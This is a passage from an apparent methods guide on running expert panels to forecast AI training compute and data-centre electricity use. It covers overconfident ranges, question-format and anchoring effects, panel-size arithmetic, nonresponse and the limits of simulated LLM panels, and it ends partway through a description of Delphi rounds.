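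The main weakness of quantile forecasts is that people tend to make their ranges too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked participants for ranges that should contain the right answer with a stated probability. The ranges contained it much less often than that, and some were only 40 percent as wide as they should have been. The participants were answering factual questions, but professionals' forecasts have shown the same pattern. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from finance executives over ten years. The returns fell within the executives' 80 percent ranges only 36 percent of the time. Many of the forecasts were for the same periods, so there were far fewer than 13,300 independent tests, but the shortfall is still large.

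If forecast errors follow a bell curve, 80 percent ranges that contain only 36 percent of outcomes would have to be 2.7 times as wide to contain 80 percent. An 80 percent range of 29.7 to 30.7 for the planner's question would become 28.8 to 31.6, which includes almost every published projection. The correction shows how badly a narrow range could mislead, but the planner should not apply it automatically, because compute experts may be better or worse calibrated than finance executives.

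Organisers can also try to get wider ranges in the first place. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people start from their best estimate and don't move far enough from it when setting the ends of the range, so asking for the ends before the median might help. Another method is to divide all possible values into intervals and have experts assign a probability to each. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge found in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010) that this significantly reduced overconfidence. For training compute, organisers could split the range from 10²⁷ to 10³² into intervals of half an order of magnitude and add an open interval at either end.

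The spread between experts is no substitute for these ranges, because experts whose medians are close together may each be very uncertain.

### A fixed year or a fixed probability

To ask about timing, organisers can fix the year and ask for a probability, as in "How likely is a run of 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030?" They can also fix the probability and ask for a year, as in "By what year will there be a 50 percent chance of such a run?" AI researchers' answers depend heavily on the format, although an expert with consistent beliefs would give consistent answers to both questions.

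In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tested the effect of question format by randomly assigning each respondent one of two formats. Half gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years within which the milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. Among the 1,714 people asked about high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 34 years away for those given fixed years and 17 years away for those given fixed probabilities.

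Reporting only one question format would have put the forecast at either 2057 or 2040. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That change is still informative because both surveys used both formats, but comparing one survey's fixed-years result with another's fixed-probabilities result would be seriously misleading.

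In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability of an event within fixed numbers of years than when asked for the year in which it would reach a fixed probability. Grace and colleagues do not explain why, but someone who sees the options 10, 20 and 50 years may take 50 years to be a reasonable time to wait, whereas someone who has to name the year in which an event becomes 90 percent likely has to accept that it will almost certainly happen.

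The statistical method could add to the gap. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, and this curve always rises to 100 percent eventually. If a respondent says 20 percent within 10 years, 30 percent within 20 and 35 percent within 50 because they doubt the milestone will ever be reached, the curve will still cross 50 percent at some distant date, although the respondent never said it would. An organiser can avoid this by asking for the probability that the event never happens.

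Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues compared similar formats in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008) and found a slight but consistent advantage for asking about the probability of fixed values, which is closer to the fixed-years format. This only weakly supports the later dates, because the experiment did not involve events decades away. The 2023 survey could be a better test, since it used the same random split for 39 specific tasks, most of which respondents expected AI to manage within ten years. As AI achieves them, researchers can compare the two groups' accuracy.

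AI Impacts, which runs the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it keeps all the formats because answers in the early surveys varied with the format used. Each respondent sees the same format throughout, to reduce confusion. AI Impacts also had test respondents think aloud as they answered, which can reveal misunderstandings that are not visible in the numbers alone.

A panel of ten or fifteen experts is too small to split into groups that answer different versions of a question, as a large survey can. For a driver such as compute, the planner should probably fix the date and ask a small panel for quantiles of the level. If the planner also wants dates, a second question can fix the level and ask for the year, and the planner can check the two answers against each other. If compute grows 5× a year, a forecast that is a factor of ten too low for a given date corresponds to a date about 17 months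 too late.

### Baselines and official projections

Most organisers show experts some background data. LEAP, for instance, provides historical baselines along with its resolution criteria. A baseline saves experts from looking up or guessing the present value, and it reduces misunderstandings about what the question covers. But people may keep their forecasts too close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

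In the best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Although the wheel's number was obviously irrelevant, the median estimate was 25 percent for participants who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent for those who had seen it stop at 65.

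Examples can have an even larger effect on very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, and were much lower when participants had seen example odds of unlikely events. Anchoring may not be the only cause, since somebody who thinks in whole percentages may not consider an answer of one in a million until an example shows that such answers are possible.

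An official projection is harder to assess than a number from a wheel of fortune, because it contains real information that experts have good reason to consider. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's panel forecast the total installed capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres. The question used the International Energy Agency's (IEA) definition, which counts sites with 100 MW of capacity as hyperscale. The IEA estimated their total capacity at 36 GW in 2024 and projected 62–108 GW by the end of 2030.

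The median forecasts for 2030 were 92 GW for experts, 86 GW for superforecasters and 83 GW for the public. All three are close to 85 GW, the middle of the IEA's range. The panellists probably saw the 36 GW baseline, in line with LEAP's usual practice. The institute does not state in its summary of the results whether the survey also showed them the IEA's projection, but they could easily have found it elsewhere.

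Some of the evidence points towards anchoring. The experts' median forecast for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 was 18 percent, which is 80 percent higher than the public's 10 percent. Their median for data centres was only 11 percent higher than the public's. The institute also notes that panellists who gave similar forecasts often disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some thought data centre construction was part of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to generate much more revenue. A shared starting point is one plausible explanation for why people with such different views gave similar numbers.

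Another possible explanation is that the forecasters had the same information about announced projects. Large data centres take years to plan and build, so anyone who follows these projects can see part of the future supply. Forecasters with the same information would agree even if none had read the IEA's projection. The published medians fit either explanation, and the organisers would need a different survey design to distinguish between the two.

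One design is to show a random half of the panel the lower end of the IEA's range and the other half the upper end, both correctly labelled. If the two halves gave median forecasts of 80 and 97 GW, a 46 GW difference between the projections would have moved the median by 17 GW, or 37 percent of that difference. This would show that the projection influenced the panel, but not that the influence was a mistake, because each half would have learned something different about the IEA's view.

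A simpler option is to collect the experts' forecasts first, then show them the projection and let them revise. A panel that only repeats the projection adds no evidence, and the first forecasts are at least independent of anything the organiser has said about it. The revisions show how much weight the experts give the projection.

### The same future in gigawatts and in percent

Another panel gave a much higher forecast of AI's electricity use, in a different unit. Its 17 experts contributed to *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a 2026 preprint. Most were researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and technology companies. Fifteen gave interviews, and 12 took part in workshops and surveys.

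In the interviews, the experts described how AI might affect efforts to limit climate change, when the effects might occur, and the best and worst cases they could imagine for 2050. The researchers used the extreme cases to set bounds and develop scenarios. Ten of the 12 survey participants had already considered extremes in these interviews, which may have helped prevent overly narrow ranges.

The panel forecast that AI's electricity use in 2030 would equal 1.7, 4.5 and 7.5 percent of the world's total electricity in 2024, at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. For 2040, the forecasts were 3.2, 10.4 and 26.9 percent. The four main scenarios use only the low and high values for electricity, not the median, so a panel that gave only point estimates could not have supplied them. In *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, the resulting effect on cumulative carbon dioxide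 emissions by 2040 ranges from 1.4 percent below a future without AI's effects to 11 percent above it.

The table compares the panel's median for 2030 with LEAP's. The conversions assume that LEAP's 92 GW would run at full power all year.

| | LEAP experts | Emissions panel |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Installed capacity at the end of 2030 | Electricity used during 2030 |
| Sites | 100 MW and above | Any size |
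| Computing | AI and everything else | AI only |
| Average power | 92 GW | 159 GW |
| Electricity in a year | 806 TWh | 1,395 TWh |
| Share of world electricity in 2024 | 2.6% | 4.5% |

Converting terawatt-hours to gigawatts doesn't create a gap between the panel's forecast and LEAP's, because 1,395 TWh divided by the 8,760 hours in a year is always 159 GW. But asking for a percentage could have influenced the experts' answers. One percentage point of the world's electricity is about 310 TWh, so an expert who rounds 4.4 percent to 4 unintentionally lowers the forecast by 124 TWh. An expert could also give a share of 2030 electricity when the question asks for a share of 2024 electricity. If total use grows by 20 percent between those years, an expert who expects AI to use 1,395 TWh would answer 3.75 percent instead of 4.5, and the researchers would convert this to about 1,160 TWh. That mistake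 would make the panel's forecast too low, so it can't explain why the forecast is higher than LEAP's.

Differences in definition matter more. Data centres rarely use all their capacity, and some of the capacity in LEAP's question will serve ordinary websites and business software. Adjusting for either would widen the gap. But LEAP's question also leaves out AI systems at smaller sites, and including them would narrow it.

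The two forecasts may also differ in whether they include cooling. The emissions researchers treated their experts' figure of 159 GW as the electricity for whole buildings, and calculated that it would leave between 100 and 145 GW for the computing equipment, depending on how efficient the buildings are. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling's share of electricity use at from about 7 percent in efficient hyperscale centres to over 30 percent in less efficient company data centres. If LEAP's respondents thought of capacity as the power of the computers alone, their 92 GW should be compared with the 100–145 GW, and the gap is smaller.

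"Hyperscale" has no standard meaning either. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Capacity to Triple by 2030, Driven by Generative AI* defines it by owner and counted 1,103 major data centres belonging to 19 companies in late 2024. The IEA's 36 GW would be enough for at most 360 sites at LEAP's 100-megawatt threshold, so most of Synergy's sites must fall below it. The growth forecasts are easier to compare than the levels. Synergy expects capacity to triple by 2030, and LEAP's median expert expects it to grow 2.6-fold from 2024.

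JLL's forecast allows a rough estimate that combines these adjustments. JLL expects 200 GW of capacity in 2030 across sites of every size, half of it for AI. If that 100 GW is the capacity of the computers alone, and cooling and other equipment add 30 percent, the total is 130 GW, or about 1,140 TWh a year at full power. If the computers ran at 70 percent of capacity on average, the total would be about 800 TWh. The emissions panel's median is 1.2 times the full-power figure and 1.75 times the lower one, so counting AI computing at every site leaves much of the gap unexplained.

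LEAP's experts also forecast AI's electricity use directly, which allows a closer comparison. Their median was 7 percent of US electricity in 2030, up from a baseline of 1 percent. If the United States uses 4,500 TWh of electricity that year and accounts for half of AI's electricity use worldwide, the world total for AI would be 630 TWh, less than half the emissions panel's median. The two forecasts would agree only if the US share were 23 percent.

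The emissions panel's median forecast also looks high compared with current data. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* puts AI and data centres together at about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use in 2024. The panel's median implies that AI alone will use three times as much in 2030. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also projects a tripling from 2025 to 2030, but only for data centres built for AI, which accounted for just part of all data centres' electricity use in 2025.

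Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in who was on the panels, what they had read and how the organisers questioned them. The panels may not disagree deeply. LEAP's 92 GW lies well inside the emissions panel's range of 60 to 264 GW, and with only 12 people in the surveys, a few different answers could have moved the median considerably.

### A compute question in full

The planner can now avoid most of these problems by asking for a level in powers of ten at two dates, so that experts can express a slowdown after 2028. The planner asks for the ends of the range before the median, and includes past data but no projections in the background. After the experts answer, the planner can show them Epoch AI's projection of 10²⁹ FLOP and record any changes to their answers.

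The source needs as much care as the answer format. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025), a forecasting question about US data centres, specifies the settings to use on Epoch AI's chart and the hour at which the organisers will read it. The planner can do the same:

> What will be the highest training compute of any AI model announced by 31 December 2028, and of any announced by 31 December 2030? Answer in FLOP as a power of ten, to one decimal place, so that 30.3 means about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Count every stage of the model's training, including the training of any earlier model that the developer built on, but leave out abandoned runs and separate experiments. For each date, give first a high value that you think the outcome has a 10 percent chance of exceeding, then a low value that you think it has a 10 percent chance of falling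 below, and finally a middle value that you think it is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The page will show the yearly growth since July 2025 that each value implies. Change any value that no longer seems right. For the outcome, we will use the highest central estimate in Epoch AI's public database of AI models, with no filters selected, at 12:00 UTC on 30 June 2029 for the first date and 30 June 2031 for the second. If the database is no longer available, we will use the median estimate of three specialists from outside the panel. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 26.7 on the answer scale. The largest language-model runs have grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. From Grok 4 to the end of 2030, growth of 1.7× a year would lead to 10²⁸ FLOP, 2.6× to 10²⁹, 4× to 10³⁰ and 6.1×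 to 10³¹.

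## How many experts a panel needs

Five to ten experts provide most of the accuracy that can be gained by averaging forecasts, but it can take 50 or more to ensure that a second panel would give nearly the same answer. A large panel can still be wrong if its members share the same mistake.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose each expert's forecast has a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. For a panel of *n* experts, the variance of the error in their average forecast is:

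*error variance = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]*

This is the rule for adding correlated driver errors, applied to experts. The sum of *n* errors has a variance of *ns² + n(n − 1)rs²*, and dividing that by *n²* gives the variance of their average. The experts share the part *rs²*, which stays the same whatever the panel's size. The rest, *(1 − r)s²*, is individual error, which is divided by *n* and so shrinks as the panel grows.

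The table uses a typical error of 0.5 OOM (about a factor of three) for one expert and a correlation of 0.3. The last column shows the typical gap between the averages of two panels drawn from the same pool.

| Experts | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between two panels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 OOM (3.2×) | 0.59 OOM (3.9×) |
| 5 | 0.33 OOM (2.1×) | 0.26 OOM (1.8×) |
| 20 | 0.29 OOM (1.9×) | 0.13 OOM (1.4×) |
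| 80 | 0.28 OOM (1.9×) | 0.07 OOM (1.2×) |
| 320 | 0.27 OOM (1.9×) | 0.03 OOM (1.1×) |

Going from one expert to five cuts the error by a third. Going from five to 80 cuts it by only another 16 percent, and no panel can get below 0.27 OOM. The gap between two panels can keep shrinking towards zero, because the error they share cancels out when the planner compares them. That gap halves each time the panels become four times as large. Adding experts therefore keeps making the result more stable long after it has stopped making it more accurate. Two panels of 320 would typically differ by 8 percent, while both would miss the true value by almost a factor of two.

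The limit can also be expressed as the number of independent experts who would be as accurate as the panel. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the example, 20 experts are equivalent to three independent experts, 80 are equivalent to 3.2, and no panel is equivalent to more than 1/*r*, or 3.3. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when the sources are dependent.

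These figures apply to averages. If individual errors follow a bell curve, they add about 57 percent more variance to a median than to an average, so the median of 20 answers is about as stable as the average of 13. The shared error is the same for both.

### Recruiting people who make different mistakes

Lowering the correlation can help more than enlarging the panel. With a correlation of 0.15 instead of 0.3, a panel of five experts would have a typical error of 0.28 OOM, slightly below the table's figure for a panel of 20.

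People with less accurate forecasts can also improve a panel if they make different mistakes. Suppose the planner has 20 AI researchers, whose average forecast has a typical error of 0.29 OOM, and adds a group of electricity and chip-supply specialists whose average has an error of 0.40 OOM. If the two groups' errors are independent, the midpoint between their averages has an error of 0.25 OOM, which is lower than the planner could reach by adding any number of AI researchers.

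Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, therefore advise organisers to choose experts from different specialities, whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem. But experts with different job titles may still make the same errors. LEAP recruited computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between these groups' forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant. If each group had a large and different error, their medians would probably have been further apart. Most of the shared error in LEAP is therefore likely to be common to all four groups, and mixing them would not remove it.

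The planner could instead look for experts who use different methods. Someone who starts from companies' construction plans may make different errors from someone who extends the trend in training compute, even if both work at the same institute.

### How strongly experts' errors are correlated

To measure the correlation, an organiser needs questions whose answers are known. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have long included such questions, called seed questions, in their expert studies. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used them to look for shared errors in 28 panels of 4 to 17 experts. They recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value for each seed question, then calculated the correlation between every pair of experts.

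The average correlation was 0.55 in a panel of eight experts on atmospheric dispersion in a joint European and American nuclear safety study, and 0.32 in a panel of five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities.

In about half of the panels, Kallen and Cooke could reject the hypothesis that the errors were independent. They considered this weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. (Their conclusion says that they rejected "dependence", evidently a misprint.) However, the test rejected independence in nine of the ten panels with at least 20 seed questions and in only three of the 16 with fewer. The tests with fewer questions probably missed correlations that were there. The exception among the ten was the panel of investment managers, so its figure of 0.32 is quite uncertain.

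Recording only the direction of each error also makes the correlation look weaker. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.55 between their directions corresponds to 0.76 between the errors themselves, and 0.32 corresponds to 0.48. The planner's assumption of 0.3 may therefore be too low. At 0.48, the typical error could not fall below 0.35 OOM however many experts were on the panel, which would make even the largest panel only about as accurate as two independent experts.

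The method also misses shared errors that always run in the same direction. If every expert on an AI panel underestimated growth on every question, for example, their errors would not vary in direction, and there would be no correlation to calculate.

### Experiments with small panels

Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts for a Delphi study. They cite Robin Hogarth's 1978 models, in which accuracy stops improving above a certain group size, and a similar recommendation by Scott Armstrong. They acknowledge that no firm rule exists and that few experiments have tested panel size directly. In 1975, Klaus Brockhoff compared Delphi groups of 5, 7, 9 and 11 people and found no clear differences in accuracy. In 1982, David Boje and Keith Murnighan found no significant differences between groups of 3, 7 and 11.

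Panel size could still matter within that range despite these results. With the planner's numbers, going from 3 to 11 experts would reduce the error from 0.37 to 0.30 OOM, or by 17 percent, and going from 5 to 11 would reduce it by 9 percent. An experiment would need many groups and many questions to detect improvements that small. But the experiments do suggest that an organiser with seven good experts would gain little accuracy from finding four more like them.

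### Resampling studies

Most evidence on larger panels comes from health research and concerns whether results can be replicated. Researchers use a computer to draw random samples from the answers to a finished survey and see how much the results vary. In one version, called bootstrapping, they return each answer to the pool before drawing the next, so the same answer can appear more than once.

In *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005) studied a panel of 23 experts on patient safety, who rated the importance of 54 items from 1 to 4. Only about 100 people in the United States met the selection criteria, which included experience with a particular set of quality standards. The organisers wanted at least 15 respondents and expected 70 percent of those recruited to reply, but all 23 did. Akins and colleagues then used bootstrapping, drawing 1,000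 and 2,000 samples from the first-round answers by computer. They concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable results, because the average ratings hardly changed.

Every bootstrap sample was drawn from the same 23 people, so the average across thousands of samples was bound to be close to the original average. Akins and colleagues also found that the standard deviation fell as the number of samples increased, and they took this as evidence of stability. For the first item, it fell from 0.568 to 0.116. But the first figure measures the spread between individual experts, and the second measures the spread between the averages of samples of 23. Dividing 0.568 by the square root of 23 gives 0.118, so the bootstrap only reproduced the result of a standard formula.

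With a spread of 0.118 for each panel's average, two panels of 23 experts would typically differ by about 0.17 points on the four-point scale. That is fairly stable, but it applies to panels with similar training, and Akins and colleagues have no data on how a more varied group would have answered.

*Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) used much more data, from the first rounds of three international surveys. These had 175, 333 and 553 participants, who rated 22, 77 and 88 items. Two of the surveys were about how to report clinical trials, and the third was about which outcomes to measure in burn care. For each sample size from 20 to 500, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples and counted the items whose median rating exactly matched that in the full survey. The table shows the average across the three surveys.

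| Sample size | Items with the same median |
|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 40 | 76% |
| 60 | 81% |
| 80 | 84% |
| 160 | 87% |
| 200 | 90% |
| 500 | 94% |

Manyara and colleagues defined 80 percent as high replicability. Average replicability passed this level at 60 participants, but one of the surveys needed 80, so they recommend a minimum of 60 to 80. Samples of 20 to 30 participants from a single group, such as clinicians or women, matched that group's own medians on 64 to 77 percent of items. They consider samples of this size sufficient for each group in a larger survey, partly because different groups tend to agree on most items. In the burn-care survey, for instance, participants from richer and poorer countries agreed on over 90 percent of items.

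Their measure makes panels look somewhat more replicable than they are. They compared each sample with the survey it came from, but an organiser wants to know whether a new panel would agree with the first. If two separate panels of 60 each match the full survey on 81 percent of items, both might match it on only about two-thirds of items. The largest samples are also partly artificial, because a sample of 500 drawn from a survey of 175 people includes many of them several times.

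The study also shows that larger panels don't reach consensus on more items. Manyara and colleagues counted the items that met a common definition of consensus, under which at least 70 percent of participants rate an item as critical and fewer than 15 percent as unimportant, or the reverse. About 69 percent of items met this definition in samples of 20, and 68 percent in samples of 500, while the variation between samples fell from 15 to 5 percent of items.

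### From ratings to numerical forecasts

A recommendation of 60 to 80 participants for health ratings doesn't automatically apply to forecasts of training compute. A rating can only be one of nine or ten whole numbers, so two panels can easily have the same median. Two panels forecasting FLOP will almost never have exactly the same median, and one extreme forecast can be a thousand times higher than the others. The whole survey can also be wrong about the size of the largest training run in 2030, whereas health ratings have no correct answer.

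The planner can instead choose how large a difference between panels is acceptable. If *t* is that difference in OOM, two panels' averages will be within it 80 percent of the time when each panel has:

*n = 2(1 − r)s² × (1.28/t)²*

With the same error and correlation as before, the required numbers are:

| Acceptable difference | Experts, using averages | Experts, using medians |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 (0.3 OOM) | 7 | 10 |
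| Factor of 1.6 (0.2 OOM) | 15 | 23 |
| 26 percent (0.1 OOM) | 58 | 90 |

Halving the acceptable difference in OOM quadruples the number of experts needed. The 58 experts in the last row are close to the number Manyara and colleagues recommend, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen for the example.

The variance of the experts' answers estimates *(1 − r)s²*, so the planner doesn't have to guess it. The planner could ask ten experts, calculate the variance and recruit more if necessary. Manyara and colleagues similarly suggest that organisers could use resampling during a Delphi study to decide when to stop recruiting.

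However, low variance is no reason to trust the forecast. The planner's first seven experts, most of whom extended the 5× trend, gave answers with a variance of only about 0.03. By the formula, panels of ten such experts would usually agree within 26 percent, but their median could still be eight times too high if there were a slowdown.

### The OECD's search for more experts

Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project asked computer scientists whether AI could solve test questions written for people. The project began with a core group of 10 to 15 experts, then tried to recruit a much larger group for questions from PISA, the international school test.

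The organisers identified 170 experienced computer scientists, 119 of them on the core group's recommendation. Only 44 answered the first email, and 18 completed the survey. Graduate students, who received €250 each, completed another 15, bringing the total to 33. The organisers had randomly divided the 44 experienced scientists into four groups of 11, offering one group €800, one co-authorship of a report, one both and one neither. Offering both worked best. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. With groups this small, that difference could be as few as four people, but it fits the reasons others gave for withdrawing, mostly a lack of time or interest.

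Baret and colleagues concluded that repeating such a large survey regularly would be very difficult, if feasible at all. They also judged from the literature and their own studies that a smaller group gives similar overall results. This is consistent with the formula, which, with the planner's numbers, predicts only about 5 percent less error from 33 experts than from 12.

Their experience does suggest one advantage of a larger panel that the formula leaves out. The experts often disagreed because only one or two of them knew of an AI system that could do the task, and they reconsidered after these colleagues shared the evidence in a meeting. If one in 20 qualified people knows such a fact, a random panel of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one person who knows it, a panel of 20 has a 64 percent chance, and a panel of 60 has a 95 percent chance. But an organiser who knows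 which specialised knowledge is needed can invite somebody who has it.

### Panel sizes in AI forecasting

AI forecasts have come from panels of very different sizes:

| Panel | Experts |
|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues' pilot study on cyber risk | Fewer than 10 |
| XPT driver questions | 14–21, including 5–7 AI specialists |
| Panel on AI and carbon emissions | 12 in the surveys |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues' Delphi study | 15, falling to 12 |
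| OECD | 10–15 in the core group, 33 in the larger survey |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | 69 economists and 52 AI experts |
| LEAP | 339 |
| Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey | 2,778 |

The smallest panels are vulnerable to individual mistakes. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misread the question, and those two were a substantial share of a small panel. The five to seven AI specialists in the XPT were enough for a rough central estimate, but not for a reliable comparison with other groups. If six specialists and 15 other experts answered the planner's question, the two groups' averages could easily differ by a factor of 2.5 by chance, given the spread assumed above.

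*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, is better suited to comparing groups. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. With that many economists and AI experts, a difference of about 40 percent between these two groups on the planner's question would be hard to attribute to chance.

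LEAP's 339 experts are the people who completed at least one of its first three surveys. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

LEAP's data show how much a result can depend on who is on the panel. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's percentiles, combined the distributions, and found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, disagreement accounted for 47 percent of the variance, and the combined distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The experts' central estimates therefore had a standard deviation of about 15 points. LEAP's median answer was 18 percent, but the averages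 of two panels of ten experts would typically differ by almost 7 points, and those of two panels of 40 by about 3 points.

Questions about the distant future need more experts. For the end of 2025, the combined distribution had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and disagreement between experts accounted for only 35 percent of the variance. The variance between experts was therefore 20 times as large for 2030 as for 2025, so a panel would need 200 experts for its average 2030 forecast to be as stable, in percentage points, as the average 2025 forecast of ten experts.

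The even split in variance also hints that LEAP's experts are overconfident. If experts are well calibrated, the variance they state should equal their average squared error, *s²*, while the variance between their forecasts is *(1 − r)s²*. The two are about equal in LEAP, so if its experts were well calibrated, *r* would be about zero and the average of several hundred experts would be almost exactly right, which is hard to believe. If *r* is actually 0.3, the experts' ranges would need to be about 1.2 times as wide. Part of the discrepancy may come from experts misreading questions, which also adds to the spread between forecasts.

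### People who decline or drop out

A large panel can still be a biased sample of the experts. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 85 percent of those contacted did not take part. LEAP's expanded list of potential participants had 4,013 names, of whom 280, or 7 percent, completed at least one survey. The rate was 11 percent for policy specialists but only 3.5 percent for people in industry. (The other 59 panellists presumably joined through referrals and other lists.)

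LEAP's respondents differed from its invitees. Employees of leading AI developers made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents. People connected with effective altruism, a movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14 percent of invitees and 28 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, and their main results hardly changed, but weighting can only correct for characteristics that the organisers recorded. If the employees who declined know about unpublished training runs, giving more weight to colleagues who don't know about them won't make up for the missing knowledge.

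Selection bias adds to the error in the same way as a mistake that everyone shares. If the experts who agree to take part give forecasts that are on average 0.2 OOM lower than those of the whole profession, this adds *0.2²* to the error variance. The typical error of 320 experts then rises from 0.27 to 0.34 OOM, slightly more than that of five experts chosen without bias. Persuading a few reluctant specialists to take part may therefore be more valuable than recruiting another hundred volunteers.

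Panels also shrink between rounds. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23 percent from the first survey to the second, and by 4 percent from the second to the third. Manyara and colleagues report that in recent Delphi studies on health research guidelines, 61 to 93 percent of those invited agreed to take part, and 11 to 33 percent of participants dropped out over all rounds. Rowe and Wright point out that accuracy would improve if the worst panellists left, but that those who leave may just be the busiest.

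Dropout can also look like a change of opinion. If the experts with the lowest forecasts leave after the first round, the median rises even though nobody has revised an answer. To avoid this, the Forecasting Research Institute measured changes in LEAP's views between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 using only the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. The planner should likewise compare rounds using only the experts who answered in both.

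To end up with 20 experts, the planner would have to invite about 50 if the panel had the lowest response rate and highest dropout rate in the health studies. If only one in ten accepted, as among the OECD's experienced computer scientists, and a third of those later dropped out, the planner would have to invite about 280.

### Simulated panels

An organiser who can't recruit enough experts may be tempted to run 50 instances of the same language model, give each one a different role, such as chip engineer or investor, and report their median forecast as the view of 50 experts.

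The formula shows why this is misleading. The instances share training data and learned habits, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated. Suppose each has a typical error of 0.5 OOM and the correlation is 0.9. The average of all 50 then has a typical error of 0.47 OOM, barely better than that of a single instance, and the 50 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts. Yet two such panels would typically differ by only 0.03 OOM, about the same as two panels of 320 people in the first table. Judging the simulated panel by its replicability would therefore greatly overstate its accuracy.

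Different roles may spread the answers out, but a wider spread isn't evidence of independent knowledge. The model can imitate a chip engineer's style without knowing anything the engineer has learned at work. Using models from several developers would probably help more, although these models learn from much of the same public text. An organiser could measure the correlation as Kallen and Cooke did, using questions that were settled after the models' training ended. Until someone has done this for the kind of question at hand, it is safest to count all instances of one model as a single panellist.

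### Sizes for different purposes

About 20 experts who complete every round is a sensible target for the planner. At LEAP's rate of about $167 per expert per survey, 80 experts would cost $10,000 more per round than 20 and reduce the error by only 4 percent. The planner could use that money to find people who are likely to make different mistakes.

Other purposes require different numbers. Except for the ratings, the table uses the planner's figures for error and correlation, and averages rather than medians.

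| Purpose | Experts who finish | What this number achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one driver | 5–10 | An error 10–20 percent above the minimum for any panel size |
| Get an estimate that a second panel would reproduce | 15 | Agreement within a factor of 1.6, four times out of five |
| Get a more precisely reproducible estimate | 58 | Agreement within 26 percent, four times out of five |
| Rate a long list of items | 60–80, with 20–30 from each group | The same median as a much larger survey on about 80 percent of items, or 64–77 percent within a group |
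| Compare two groups of experts | 20–30 in each | Detection of differences of about a factor of 1.6–1.8 or more |
| Test two versions of a question | 70 for each version | An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a factor of 1.6 |
| Test for a smaller effect of wording | 270 for each version | An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 26 percent |
| Find a fact that one expert in 20 knows | 60 chosen at random | A 95 percent chance that at least one panellist knows it |

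## Rounds, discussion and weighting

After a panel has answered, the organiser has to combine the experts' private forecasts into one published figure. The organiser can show the experts each other's answers, let them discuss, ask them again, and give some experts' forecasts more weight. Exchanging reasons seems worthwhile, though the experiments that support it are small. Weighting takes more preparation than most panels can manage.

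### What happens in a Delphi round

In the classical form of Delphi that Rowe and Wright describe, a study runs as follows:

1. The experts name the issues that matter, without a questionnaire to guide them.
2. The organiser turns the issues into questions with numerical answers.
3. Each expert answers privately.
4. The organiser returns the panel's median and its quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.
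5. The experts revise their answers if they wish. The organiser may ask anyone outside the quartiles to explain why, anonymously.
6. The organiser repeats steps 4 and 5 until the answers stop moving.

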